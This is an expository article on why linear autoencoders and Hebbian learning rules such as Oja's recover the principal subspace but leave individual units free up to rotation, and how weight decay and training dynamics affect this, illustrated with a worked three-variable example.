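# Why linear autoencoders and Hebbian learning find the principal subspace but not individual units, and what fixes the units

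## Codes, subspaces and bases

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, the activities of its hidden units, and computes its output from that list. Training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, to improve a single quantity called the objective. A common objective is the average squared difference between the output and a target. After training, a researcher can present many inputs and record which ones make a given unit active. Some units respond mainly to one kind of input. In networks trained to classify photographs, units in the early layers respond to small patches of stripes at a particular angle, as many neurons in the primary visual cortex do. Finding these stripe detectors in a trained network does not by itself show that the classification objective requires them.

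Neuroscientists also use optimization to explain brains. Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023), in *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, recommend optimizing a network for a task that people perform and then checking which properties of human behaviour and brain activity appear in it. A match is suggestive but can mislead. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* points out that infinitely many objectives can share one minimum, so weights that minimize an objective do not prove that the system was following it. The converse problem affects single units, because one objective can have infinitely many minima, and a unit may respond to quite different things at different minima. This usually happens because, as Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) describe in *Convex Efficient Coding*, one can often rotate a population's activity without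 changing performance on the task, even though the rotation scrambles every neuron's tuning curve (the curve that relates its activity to the stimulus). The objective may then explain a good deal about the population but not why a particular neuron responds to a particular stimulus.

A linear autoencoder is a network without nonlinearities that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a small number of hidden units. A layer of linear units can also learn by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection in proportion to the joint activity of the two units it links. Erkki Oja devised the best-known rules of this type. Both systems find the subspace spanned by the directions in which their data vary most, but their individual units need not match those directions.

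Whether a model's coordinates are arbitrary or special determines which methods of analysis make sense. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) write in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* that if the coordinates are arbitrary, reading information off single neurons recovers nothing that a random direction would not. If they are special, methods that ignore them miss real structure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network whose activity is a single number, including a weighted combination of neurons. Here the word has a narrower meaning, one coordinate of a hidden layer, because the question is whether such a coordinate is any better than a weighted combination.

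### Linear codes and principal directions

Each input is a point x with m coordinates, with the average subtracted so that the cloud of points is centred on the origin. A linear encoder with k units is a k × m matrix W1, and the code is z = W1x. Each row of W1 is an arrow in the input space. Projection onto the arrow's line moves each point to the nearest place on that line. If the arrow has length one, the unit's activity is the point's new position along the line, measured from the origin. Projection onto a plane likewise moves each point to the nearest place on the plane. The decoder, an m × k matrix W2, maps the code back to the input space by multiplying each column of W2 by the activity of the corresponding unit and adding the results.

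The covariance matrix C summarizes how the cloud spreads. Its diagonal holds the variance of each input coordinate, and the entry in row i and column j is the average product of coordinates i and j. The variance of the data along any arrow a of length one is aᵀCa. A roughly ellipsoidal cloud, like a squashed rugby ball, has a long, a middle and a short axis. These axes are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches without turning. Each eigenvector a satisfies Ca = λa, where the stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue.

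Principal component analysis (PCA), which goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, finds these axes by maximizing variance. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, give the standard derivation. The goal is to maximize the variance aᵀCa subject to aᵀa = 1. Introducing a Lagrange multiplier λ turns this into maximizing aᵀCa − λ(aᵀa − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives Ca = λa, so the best arrow must be an eigenvector. The variance along it is aᵀCa = λaᵀa = λ, so the best eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. Repeating the search among arrows whose activities are uncorrelated with those already found yields the second eigenvector, then the third, and so on. These principal directions are at right angles to one another, and their eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the data.

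Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the method with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first principal direction accounts for 78.8% of the variance and weights all nine measurements with the same sign, so it measures overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, an aspect of shape. Two numbers per tooth therefore keep over 95% of the variation, and a palaeontologist can interpret both.

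The sign of each direction is always arbitrary, because if a satisfies Ca = λa, so does −a. Different software may therefore plot the same teeth upside down. When all the eigenvalues differ, the data determine everything else about the directions. When two eigenvalues coincide, so that Ca = λa and Cb = λb, then C(a + b) = λ(a + b), and every other direction in the plane of a and b is also an eigenvector. *σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) illustrates these cases with shapes. A rectangle or an ellipse is longer in one direction than the other, so variance determines its orientation. A square and a circle have the same variance in every direction, so variance cannot orient either one. Another criterion might use the square's corners, but the circle, which is what Gaussian data with equal variances look like, has no feature that could orient it.

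### A plane and the axes drawn on it

The first k principal directions span the principal subspace. When k = 2, this subspace is a plane, like a tabletop. We can describe a point on the table with two numbers by laying graph paper on it and reading off the coordinates. Turning the paper changes the coordinates but does not move the table. The table is the subspace, and the axes on the paper are a basis for it. PCA finds both, so it is easy to forget that they are separate results.

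The projection of a point x onto the subspace is the same whichever orthonormal basis is used. Let U be an m × k matrix whose columns are orthogonal unit vectors spanning the subspace. The projection of x is then UUᵀx. Changing to another orthonormal basis replaces U by UQ, where Q is a k × k matrix with QQᵀ = I, and the projection becomes UQQᵀUᵀx = UUᵀx.

Statisticians have long used this freedom to make the leading components easier to read. Jolliffe and Cadima describe how analysts rotate them, typically by a criterion called varimax that favours weights which are either large or close to zero. The rotation loses none of the variance within the subspace, but it spreads that variance more evenly over the components, and each component no longer takes as much of the remaining variance as it can. That one-at-a-time property singles out the principal directions among all the bases of their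 subspace, and a method that scores only the k components together does not use it. Keeping one more component leaves the earlier principal directions unchanged, whereas a rotated set can change completely.

### Changes that leave an objective the same

A k × k matrix G acts on a code by replacing z with Gz. If G is invertible, G⁻¹ recovers the original code, so the new code carries the same information, though G may stretch some directions and change the angles between the axes. An orthogonal matrix is an invertible matrix whose inverse is its transpose. It preserves lengths and angles, so it can only rotate the code, reflect it, or both. Reordering the units and flipping their signs are also orthogonal transformations, but they do little harm because each unit still measures the same thing, with a different index or the opposite sign. Kanavati and colleagues call rotation the worst of the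 possible ambiguities because it turns every unit into a mixture of the original units.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a symmetry as a reversible change T of the weights w that leaves the loss L (the objective that training lowers) the same, so that L(T(w)) = L(w). Their simplest example is a two-layer linear network with output W2W1x. Replacing W1 by GW1 and W2 by W2G⁻¹, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the output unchanged because W2G⁻¹GW1x = W2W1x. Any objective that depends on the weights only through the output is therefore unchanged too, but G can change a penalty on the size of the weights. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) applies the same cancellation to each pair of neighbouring layers in deeper linear networks, and distinguishes it from rotations of the data, which leave the loss unchanged only if the network's outer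 layers rotate with them.

If some weights w minimize the objective, then T(w) minimizes it as well. When rotations are symmetries, the reconstruction can be as good as possible whether unit 1 measures the size of a tooth or an even mixture of size and shape. The quality of the reconstruction therefore can't explain why unit 1 measures one rather than the other.

Measures for comparing networks also have symmetries. A standard way to compare a model with a brain is to fit each recorded neuron by a linear combination of the model's units. An invertible linear change of the model's code does not affect the quality of an unpenalized fit, because the fitted coefficients absorb the change. Agreement up to such a linear map is therefore no evidence about individual units. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) calls this agreement weak alignment and distinguishes it from strong alignment,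 in which single units match one to one up to scale.

### An example with three inputs and two units

Suppose the data have three uncorrelated coordinates x1, x2 and x3 with variances 9, 4 and 1, so C = diag(9, 4, 1). The principal directions are the three coordinate axes, unique up to sign, and the total variance is 14. A network describes each point with two hidden units.

In the aligned code, the units copy the first two coordinates, so z1 = x1 and z2 = x2. Their variances are 9 and 4, and their covariance is 0. The decoder copies z1 and z2 back to the first two coordinates and sets the third to its average, zero, which is the best estimate available. The reconstruction is therefore (x1, x2, 0), and the squared error is x3², which averages 1.

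Now turn the code by 45 degrees. The new units are

u1 = (z1 − z2)/√2 and u2 = (z1 + z2)/√2.

Since z1 and z2 are uncorrelated, both new variances are (9 + 4)/2 = 6.5. The covariance of z1 − z2 with z1 + z2 is the variance of z1 minus that of z2, so the covariance of u1 and u2 is (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5. The decoder turns the code back:

(u1 + u2)/√2 = z1 = x1 and (u2 − u1)/√2 = z2 = x2.

The reconstruction is again (x1, x2, 0), with an average error of 1. For the point (3, 2, 1), the aligned code is (3, 2) and the turned code is about (0.71, 3.54), but both decoders return (3, 2, 0).

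Any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees. At an angle θ, the two variances are 9cos²θ + 4sin²θ and 9sin²θ + 4cos²θ, and the covariance is 2.5 sin 2θ. The angle changes how the variance is divided between the units, but the total is always 13. The next table compares these two codes with one produced by an invertible but non-orthogonal matrix and one that uses the wrong plane.

| Code | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Variances | Covariance | Variance lost |
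| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned | x1 | x2 | 9 and 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (x1 − x2)/√2 | (x1 + x2)/√2 | 6.5 and 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Sheared | x1 | x1 + x2 | 9 and 13 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong plane | x1 | x3 | 9 and 1 | 0 | 4 |

The sheared code has no more reconstruction error than the others because its decoder can recover x2 by subtracting unit 1 from unit 2. The code in the last row has uncorrelated units but four times the error. The error therefore depends on which plane the code captures, not on the units used to represent it.

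The turned code also preserves the principal directions. Its covariance matrix has 6.5 on the diagonal and 2.5 off it, so the eigenvalues are 6.5 + 2.5 = 9 and 6.5 − 2.5 = 4. PCA on the two activities uses their joint statistics to recover x1 and x2, up to sign, even though neither unit represents one of these directions by itself.

### The claim, and where a preferred basis could come from

The claim to examine is that a linear autoencoder trained only to minimize reconstruction error, or a layer of linear units that all follow the same Hebbian rule of Oja's type, learns the principal subspace but leaves the basis within it open. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, write of the autoencoder that this subspace "has no preferred basis". If the claim is right, then wherever the units of a trained network do line up with particular directions,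 something else must have selected those directions: the objective, the statistics of the data, or the architecture together with the optimizer. The objective may include a term that rotation changes, such as a heavier penalty on some units than on others. The data may distinguish certain directions by their variance or non-Gaussian shape, but this can select a basis only if the learning process is sensitive to the difference. In the example, the variances 9 and 4 differ, but the reconstruction error is 1 for both codes. A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately treats the units' own axes differently from rotated ones. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, may do so too; Adam, for example, scales each weight's update separately.

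## What the reconstruction loss of a linear autoencoder determines

Put the n centred data points side by side as the columns of an m × n matrix X. The columns of W1X are then their codes, the columns of W2W1X are their reconstructions, and the reconstruction loss is

L(W1, W2) = ‖X − W2W1X‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all entries. Dividing by n gives the average squared error of a data point, the quantity in the running example. Practical networks usually add a constant, or bias, to each unit and each output. Kunin and colleagues show that the best biases only subtract the average from the data, so a centred problem loses nothing by leaving them out.

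The product W2W1 is an m × m matrix, but its rank is at most k because everything passes through k units. Carl Eckart and Gale Young found the closest matrix of limited rank to a given matrix in 1936, and Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp characterized the minima of the linear autoencoder's reconstruction loss in 1988. The result follows from Pythagoras's theorem and routine algebra.

### Why the best reconstruction is a projection

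If the decoder W2 is fixed and its k columns are linearly independent, every reconstruction is a combination of these columns and so lies in the k-dimensional subspace they span. The point in that subspace nearest to x is Px, the orthogonal projection of x. The encoder W1 = (W2ᵀW2)⁻¹W2ᵀ, the pseudoinverse of W2, reaches this point for every x, because W2W1 then equals P. With this optimal encoder, the decoder affects the error only through the subspace its columns span.

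Since x − Px is perpendicular to Px, the Pythagorean theorem gives ‖x‖² = ‖Px‖² + ‖x − Px‖². Averaging over the data shows that the total variance is the variance inside the subspace plus the average error. The subspace with the smallest error therefore captures the most variance.

To find it, let a1, …, am be the principal directions and λ1, …, λm their eigenvalues in decreasing order. The captured variance is

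λ1p1 + λ2p2 + … + λmpm,

where pi = ‖Pai‖² is the squared length of the projection of ai onto the subspace. Each pi lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k. The sum is largest when the k largest eigenvalues each get a weight of 1 and the others get nothing, and then the subspace contains a1, …, ak. So the best product W2W1 is the projection onto the principal subspace, and the remaining error is λk+1 + … + λm. The solution is unique as long as λk is larger than λk+1. A decoder with linearly dependent columns spans a smaller subspace and cannot do better.

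In the running example, the captured variance is 9p1 + 4p2 + p3, where p1 + p2 + p3 = 2. Its maximum is 13, which leaves an error of 1, the same error that the aligned, turned and sheared codes all had.

Testing the networks on new data does not distinguish these codes. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) points out that the distance of a new input from the principal subspace exactly determines its reconstruction error. Two networks that have learned the same subspace therefore have the same error on every input, including inputs that were not in their training data.

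### The other critical points

Baldi and Hornik showed that the loss has no local minima that would leave gradient descent with a poor subspace, although it is not convex in W1 and W2 together. They assumed that the eigenvalues are positive and all different, and described every critical point, meaning every setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. At a critical point, the network projects the data onto the span of at most k principal directions, and its error is the total variance minus the sum of their eigenvalues. The set {a1, …, ak} gives the minimum. Every other set gives a saddle point, where some small changes to the weights lower the loss and others raise it.

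The proof gives a direction from each saddle in which the error falls. Suppose the network keeps ai but omits aj, although λj is larger than λi. Replace ai by the tilted arrow (ai + εaj)/√(1 + ε²), which also has length one. The variance along it is (λi + ε²λj)/(1 + ε²), so the error falls by ε²(λj − λi)/(1 + ε²), however small ε is. In the example, the code that copies x1 and x3 has an error of 4, and tilting x3 towards x2 with ε = 0.1 lowers it by about 0.03. For small ε, the reduction is roughly proportional to ε², so the slope at the saddle is zero.

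The table lists the critical points of the example. The last column gives the number of independent directions in which the loss curves downwards, calculated with a formula from Kunin and colleagues.

| Directions that the network keeps | Average error | Ways down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 only | 5 | 2 |
| x2 and x3 | 9 | 2 |
| x2 only | 10 | 3 |
| x3 only | 13 | 4 |
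| None | 14 | 6 |

A network that keeps x2 and x3 can turn either of them towards x1. One that keeps only x1 has spare capacity to pick up x2 or x3. In a separate paper, Baldi warned that saddles with lower error are harder to leave because fewer directions reduce the error further, and the example fits this pattern. Gradient descent could in principle stall at a saddle, but Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice because the usual procedure computes each step from one or a few examples and so does not follow the true gradient exactly.

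Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* proved a 1989 conjecture that every local minimum is global in linear networks of any depth and width, not just those with one hidden layer. However, deeper networks can have saddles where no direction curves downwards, and these are harder to leave.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

A linear autoencoder should therefore find the right subspace. What its units do there is another matter. Since G⁻¹ and G cancel, the weights GW1 and W2G⁻¹ give the same loss as W1 and W2 for any invertible G. At the minimum, this symmetry accounts for all of the freedom. Let U be the matrix whose columns are a1, …, ak. The columns of the best W2 span the same subspace as those of U, so W2 = UG⁻¹ for some invertible G. The matching encoder is the pseudoinverse of this decoder, which works out to GUᵀ. The minima are exactly the pairs

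W1 = GUᵀ and W2 = UG⁻¹,

with one pair for every invertible G.

A k × k matrix has k² entries, and an invertible matrix stays invertible when its entries change slightly, so the set of minima has k² dimensions. In the example, which has 12 weights, the set of minima has four dimensions. Starting from the aligned code, one can rotate the code, stretch unit 1, stretch unit 2, or shear the axes towards each other without changing the error. Changing the weights in the remaining eight dimensions raises the error.

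At some of these minima, the two units' activities are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose unit 1 copies x1 and unit 2 computes x1 + 0.01x2. Unit 2 would look redundant in a recording, but the decoder can recover x2 by subtracting unit 1's activity from unit 2's and multiplying by 100, so the error is still 1.

Baldi and Hornik expected that ordinary training would produce a G that looked rather random. They thought this was the main reason why earlier simulations had not revealed the connection with PCA, and why the work seemed to be spread evenly over the hidden units. If G is the identity, unit i computes aiᵀx and represents the ith principal direction, but this choice of G does not lower the loss, so training need not reach it.

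The extra minima come from describing a subspace by weights. Kunin and colleagues remove them by defining the loss directly on subspaces, as the sum of the squared distances from the data points to a k-dimensional plane through the origin. If the eigenvalues are positive and distinct, this loss has "m choose k" critical points, one for each way of picking k of the m principal directions, and only one is a minimum.

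In the example, the plane lies in three dimensions, so it has a single perpendicular direction. If v = (v1, v2, v3) is a vector of length one in that direction, the average error is 9v1² + 4v2² + v3². This has three critical points, which are a minimum of 1 where v lies along x3, a saddle at 4 where it lies along x2, and a maximum of 9 where it lies along x1. Treating the error as a function of the plane removes the four flat dimensions, but it also removes the individual units, because a plane does not determine a particular set of axes within it.

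### Equal weight decay leaves the rotations

Weight decay is a penalty on the squares of the weights, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. It is so common that papers sometimes mention it only in passing. Kunin and colleagues analyse what happens when the encoder and decoder receive the same penalty. With strength γ, the objective is

(1/n)‖X − W2W1X‖² + γ(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²).

They leave out the factor 1/n. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) includes it, and the numbers below follow that convention.

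This objective depends on more than the product W2W1, so G can change it. Suppose a unit's encoder and decoder weights each have a squared length of 1. Doubling the encoder weights and halving the decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged but raises the unit's share of the penalty from 2γ to 4.25γ. Shears raise the penalty for a similar reason, as the decoder weights of 100 in the strange code above suggest. The sum of the squared entries of G and G⁻¹ is smallest when G is orthogonal. An orthogonal G preserves the sum of the squared weights, so codes that differ only by a rotation have the same penalty.

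Kunin and colleagues prove that every critical point of this objective satisfies W1 = W2ᵀ, which they call the Transpose Theorem. Write R = (I − W2W1)C, where C is the covariance matrix. Setting the derivatives with respect to W1 and W2 to zero gives

γW1 = W2ᵀR and γW2 = RW1ᵀ.

Splitting R into two parts and using the second equation gives

R = (I − W2W1)C(I − W2W1)ᵀ + γW2W2ᵀ.

Both terms are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues, so the same holds for R. The transpose of the second equation is then γW2ᵀ = W1R. Subtracting it from the first and collecting terms leaves

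(W1 − W2ᵀ)(R + γI) = 0.

All eigenvalues of R + γI are at least γ, so this matrix is invertible and W1 − W2ᵀ must be zero. Kunin and colleagues also note that when a network has one unit, shares its weights between encoder and decoder, and has no weight decay, the decoder's gradient step is Oja's rule, which is a form of Hebbian learning.

The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction. Consider one principal direction with variance λ, and let f be the weight along it in both the encoder and the decoder. Its contribution to the objective is λ(1 − f²)² + 2γf², which is smallest at f² = 1 − γ/λ. If γ exceeds λ, the best f is zero and the network drops the direction altogether, much as probabilistic PCA drops directions whose variance is below the noise level. When the first k eigenvalues all exceed γ, the minima are

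W1 = QFUᵀ and W2 = UFQᵀ,

where F is the diagonal matrix of the factors f and Q is any orthogonal matrix. The freedom has fallen from k² dimensions to k(k − 1)/2, or from four to one in the example.

With γ = 1, the example's factors are √(1 − 1/9) = 0.943 for x1 and √(1 − 1/4) = 0.866 for x2. Because they differ, the decoder as a whole now determines the principal directions, which a singular value decomposition can recover. This decomposition writes a matrix as the product of a matrix with orthonormal columns (the left singular vectors), a diagonal matrix with non-negative entries (the singular values), and the transpose of another matrix with orthonormal columns. W2 = UFQᵀ already has this form. When the singular values differ, the left singular vectors are unique up to sign, so they must be the principal directions. The singular values also determine the variances, since λ = γ/(1 − f²).

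None of this information belongs to a single unit. After a turn of 45 degrees, the two columns of the decoder are

(0.667, −0.612, 0) and (0.667, 0.612, 0).

Each unit mixes x1 and x2 in nearly equal parts, but W2W2ᵀ is diagonal, with entries 0.889, 0.75 and 0, so its first two eigenvectors are the x1 and x2 axes. Recovering the principal directions requires all the decoder weights and a further computation that the network does not perform. Bao and colleagues show that unequal decay removes the remaining rotations.

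A penalty's effect depends on where it acts. The penalty γ‖W2W1‖² depends only on the product, so inserting G and G⁻¹ leaves it unchanged. It shrinks the reconstruction along each principal direction by the factor λ/(λ + γ), which gives 0.9 and 0.8 in the example, but it does not determine how the reconstruction is divided between encoder and decoder. Kunin and colleagues show that a linear autoencoder trained to recover clean data from inputs with added random noise minimizes this penalty on average, so adding noise does not determine what the units represent either.

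### What the experiments recovered

Kunin and colleagues checked these predictions on a 20 × 20 data matrix with singular values 1, 2, …, 20 and random singular vectors. They trained autoencoders with ten hidden units under the plain loss, the product penalty and equal weight decay, using 4,000 passes through the data and a penalty strength of 10. The encoder converged to the transpose of the decoder only under equal weight decay. As the theory predicts, the singular vectors of the product W2W1 matched the principal directions, up to sign, under both penalties but not under the plain loss. The plain loss makes W2W1 a projection, which treats all directions in the principal subspace alike, whereas each penalty shrinks different directions by different amounts.

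The product W2W1 describes the network's mapping from input to output, so this result does not yet concern the decoder by itself. A second experiment tested the decoder directly, using nine hidden units and 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. It compared the decoder's left singular vectors with the principal directions, and they matched only in the network with equal weight decay. The product penalty did not produce a match, as expected, because an arbitrary G can distort the decoder without changing W2W1.

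In *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, Plaut (2018) trained a linear autoencoder with 16 hidden units on the 60,000 MNIST training images. The decoder's columns looked nothing like the principal directions, but its left singular vectors were approximately equal to them, except that seven had the opposite sign. The first version of the paper offered a theorem to explain this. According to the theorem, the left singular vectors match the principal directions, up to sign, for any decoder that minimizes the plain reconstruction error.

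The sheared code in the running example is a counterexample to any such theorem. Its units are x1 and x1 + x2, and its decoder has the columns (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0). This autoencoder reconstructs the data as well as any linear autoencoder with two units can, but its decoder's left singular vectors are tilted by about 32 degrees from the principal directions.

Kunin and colleagues found the explanation in Plaut's code, which trained the network with weight decay. Plaut retracted the theorem after corresponding with them. In the later version of the paper, Plaut calls the statement a hypothesis, says that the earlier proof was wrong, and mentions weight decay in one sentence, as beneficial. The observation was sound, but the network was trained on a different objective from the one in the theorem. Explaining a network's representation by its objective therefore requires checking what the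 training code minimized.

### How training moves along the flat directions

Without weight decay, the loss is constant over a k²-dimensional set of minima, and where the weights end up depends on how training starts and proceeds. The simplest case is gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent on the whole data set with infinitely small steps. It conserves the matrix

B = W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ,

whose ith diagonal entry compares the squared length of unit i's decoder weights with that of its encoder weights. Up to a constant factor, gradient flow changes W1 at the rate W2ᵀR and W2 at the rate RW1ᵀ, with R as before. The rates of change of W2ᵀW2 and W1W1ᵀ are then both W2ᵀRW1ᵀ plus its transpose, so their difference stays constant.

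If the initial weights are tiny, B is almost zero. At a minimum of the loss, B equals (GGᵀ)⁻¹ − GGᵀ, which is zero only if G is orthogonal. Gradient flow from tiny weights therefore ends close to a rotated version of the aligned code, even without weight decay, and the random initial weights determine the rotation.

In practice, training takes steps of finite size and computes each one from a small random sample, or minibatch. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that this makes the balance drift towards large decoder weights and small encoder weights.

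The running example shows why. The aligned code reconstructs the point (3, 2, 1) as (3, 2, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 1) perpendicular to the plane. No small change to the code could reduce this error, so the encoder's gradient is exactly zero. The decoder could reduce it by tilting its columns out of the plane. With step size η, the update adds 3η to the third entry of the first column and 2η to that of the second. These updates cancel over the whole data set because x3 is uncorrelated with x1 and x2, but they rarely cancel completely in a minibatch. The remainder is perpendicular to the columns, so it lengthens them whatever its sign. Later steps pull the columns back towards the plane, but they nearly conserve B and so do not undo the gain.

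The argument depends on a reconstruction error that the network cannot remove. An autoencoder with at least as many hidden units as inputs can reconstruct every input exactly, and when it does, both the error and the systematic drift disappear.

The drift is slow. For minibatches of size b, changes in scale accumulate over about b/η² steps, whereas the network returns to the set of minima within about 1/η steps. With b = 32 and η = 0.005, which Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth used in one simulation, these are 1.28 million and 200 steps. For Gaussian data, the drift along a principal direction is proportional to the variance in that direction times the total variance outside the subspace. In the example, this product is 9 for x1 and 4 for x2.

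The decoder weights cannot keep growing, because larger weights make the loss surface more sharply curved, and gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size η times the curvature exceeds about 2. The squared decoder scale along every direction therefore levels off near 2/(ηλ1), so a smaller step size allows a larger final scale. Simulations with 20 inputs and ten hidden units matched both the predicted growth and this limit. The reconstruction error barely changes as the weights grow, because the network computes essentially the same function throughout.

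The drift stretches the decoder along each principal direction at a different rate, but this does not match the directions to individual units. In the simulations that tracked these rates, each scale belonged to one unit only because Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth started those networks with the units already aligned with the principal directions. If the code starts out rotated, the stretching affects combinations of units. The principal directions may then be readable from the whole decoder for a time, as they are under weight decay, but the differences that reveal them fade as the scales approach their common ceiling.

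A unit with small activities and large decoder weights can contribute as much to the reconstruction as one with large activities and small decoder weights, so the scales don't measure a unit's importance either. Ranking units by the variance of their activity may reflect little more than how long the network has been training.

Minibatch noise cannot favour one rotation over another either. Suppose two copies of a network train on the same minibatches, the first starting from W1 and W2 and the second from QW1 and W2Qᵀ, where Q is orthogonal. At every step the second copy's gradients are the first copy's with the same rotation applied, so the second network remains a rotated version of the first throughout training. If the initial weights are independent Gaussians with equal variance, every rotation of the starting point is equally likely, so every rotation of the result is too. The noise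 can still move a given network from one rotation to another, as Pashakhanloo found in earlier work. The argument holds for plain gradient descent, with or without equal weight decay, but not for Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are written.

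## What Hebbian learning rules converge to

Gradient descent on the reconstruction loss does not determine the rotation of the code, because the loss does not depend on it. A Hebbian rule does not use this loss, and it gives a single unit a definite role. But when several units all follow the same rule, the rotation is again undetermined.

### One unit

A linear unit with weight vector w responds to an input x with activity z = wᵀx. The simplest Hebbian rule adds ηzx to w after each input, where η is a small learning rate. Averaging over the data gives dw/dt = Cw, so the component of w along the ith principal direction grows as e^(λᵢt). In the running example, with variances 9, 4 and 1, the component along x1 outgrows the component along x2 by a factor of e^(5t). The weight vector therefore turns towards the first principal direction, but it grows without limit. Its squared length changes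 at the rate 2z², so it never shrinks.

Oja (1982), in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*, kept the turning and removed the growth by dividing the weights by their length after every step. The biological motive was that the synapses of one neuron may compete for a limited supply of receptor molecules, membrane surface or energy. If w has length one before the step, the squared length after it is

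‖w + ηzx‖² = 1 + 2ηz² + terms in η².

Dividing by the length is therefore the same, to first order in η, as multiplying by 1 − ηz². Multiplying out and dropping the terms in η² gives Oja's rule:

Δw = ηz(x − zw).

The new term −ηz²w is a leak that grows with the strength of the unit's response. Each synapse can compute it from its own weight and the unit's activity. Suppose w = (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the input is (3, 2, 1), so z is about 3.54. The plain Hebbian step is η(10.6, 7.1, 3.5), which mostly lengthens w. Oja's step is η(1.8, −1.8, 3.5), which is perpendicular to w, so to first order it turns w without changing its length.

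The average form of the rule is dw/dt = Cw − (wᵀCw)w. Let ci be the component of w along the ith principal direction. Then

dci/dt = (λi − wᵀCw)ci.

The term wᵀCw is the same for every component, so it cancels from their ratios, and ci/c1 changes as e^((λi − λ1)t). In the example, c2/c1 shrinks as e^(−5t) and c3/c1 as e^(−8t), until only the first component is left. The length of w settles at one. By Oja's theorem, if the largest eigenvalue is distinct and w does not start exactly perpendicular to a1, then w converges to a1 or −a1, whichever is closer to the initial w. The theorem applies to the averaged equation. The weights of the actual rule follow that equation's solution if the learning rate shrinks suitably, for example in proportion to 1/t, and fluctuate around the same direction if the rate stays small but constant.

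The data thus determine a single unit up to its sign. This is consistent with the autoencoder's rotational freedom, because a one-dimensional code has no second axis to rotate towards.

### Several units

If two units follow Oja's rule independently, both converge to the first principal direction. In the example, each would copy x1 or −x1, and the best reconstruction from both would have an average error of 5, the same as from one unit. The units must interact in some way to learn different directions. Oja noted in 1982 that a network would need lateral connections between its units, but left them out of the analysis.

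One way to add an interaction is to change what each unit subtracts from the input. Put the units' weight vectors into the rows of a k × m matrix W, so that the code is z = Wx. An independent unit i learns from x − ziwi, the part of the input that its own activity does not explain. Under the subspace rule, every unit learns from the part that all the units together leave unexplained:

ΔW = ηz(x − Wᵀz)ᵀ.

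*Convergence Analysis of Local Feature Extraction Algorithms* (Hornik and Kuan, 1990) reports that three people introduced this rule independently: Williams in 1985 as a symmetric error-correction algorithm, Baldi in 1988 as a simplification of backpropagation for a linear autoencoder, and Oja in 1989 as the subspace algorithm. Baldi's derivation connects the rule to the reconstruction loss. In an autoencoder whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder, Wᵀz is the reconstruction, and the rule is the decoder's part of the gradient step. The encoder's part is zero whenever the rows of W are orthonormal, so from then on the Hebbian rule and gradient descent on the reconstruction error make the same update.

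Averaging over the data replaces zxᵀ by WC and zzᵀ by WCWᵀ, which gives

dW/dt = WC(I − WᵀW).

Now rotate the code by an orthogonal matrix Q. Since QᵀQ = I, the product (QW)ᵀ(QW) equals WᵀW, and the right-hand side for QW is

QWC(I − WᵀW) = Q dW/dt.

If W solves the equation, QW changes at this rate, so QW solves it too. The same cancellation works for each update, so if two networks receive the same inputs and their initial weights differ by a rotation, their weights will always differ by that same rotation, as they do under plain gradient descent.

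The code turned by 45 degrees has weight vectors (0.71, −0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0). WᵀW is then diagonal with entries 1, 1 and 0, so multiplying by I − WᵀW keeps only the third coordinate. The rows of WC are (6.4, −2.8, 0) and (6.4, 2.8, 0), which are zero in that coordinate, so the product WC(I − WᵀW) is zero. The learning rule therefore leaves this code unchanged, even though both units mix x1 and x2 and neither represents a principal direction.

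In the example, the matrix W has six entries, so small changes to the aligned code fall into six independent kinds. Under the average equation, each kind decays as e^(−rt), with the rate r listed in the table.

| Small change to the aligned code | Rate of decay |
| --- | --- |
| Lengthen unit 1 | 18 |
| Lengthen unit 2 | 8 |
| Shear the two units towards each other | 13 |
| Tilt unit 1 towards x3 | 8 |
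| Tilt unit 2 towards x3 | 3 |
| Rotate both units within the plane | 0 |

The rule corrects changes in the lengths of the weight vectors, the right angle between them and the plane they span, but it does not correct rotation within that plane. Because it corrects the lengths, it also prevents the slow drift in scale that affects an autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights.

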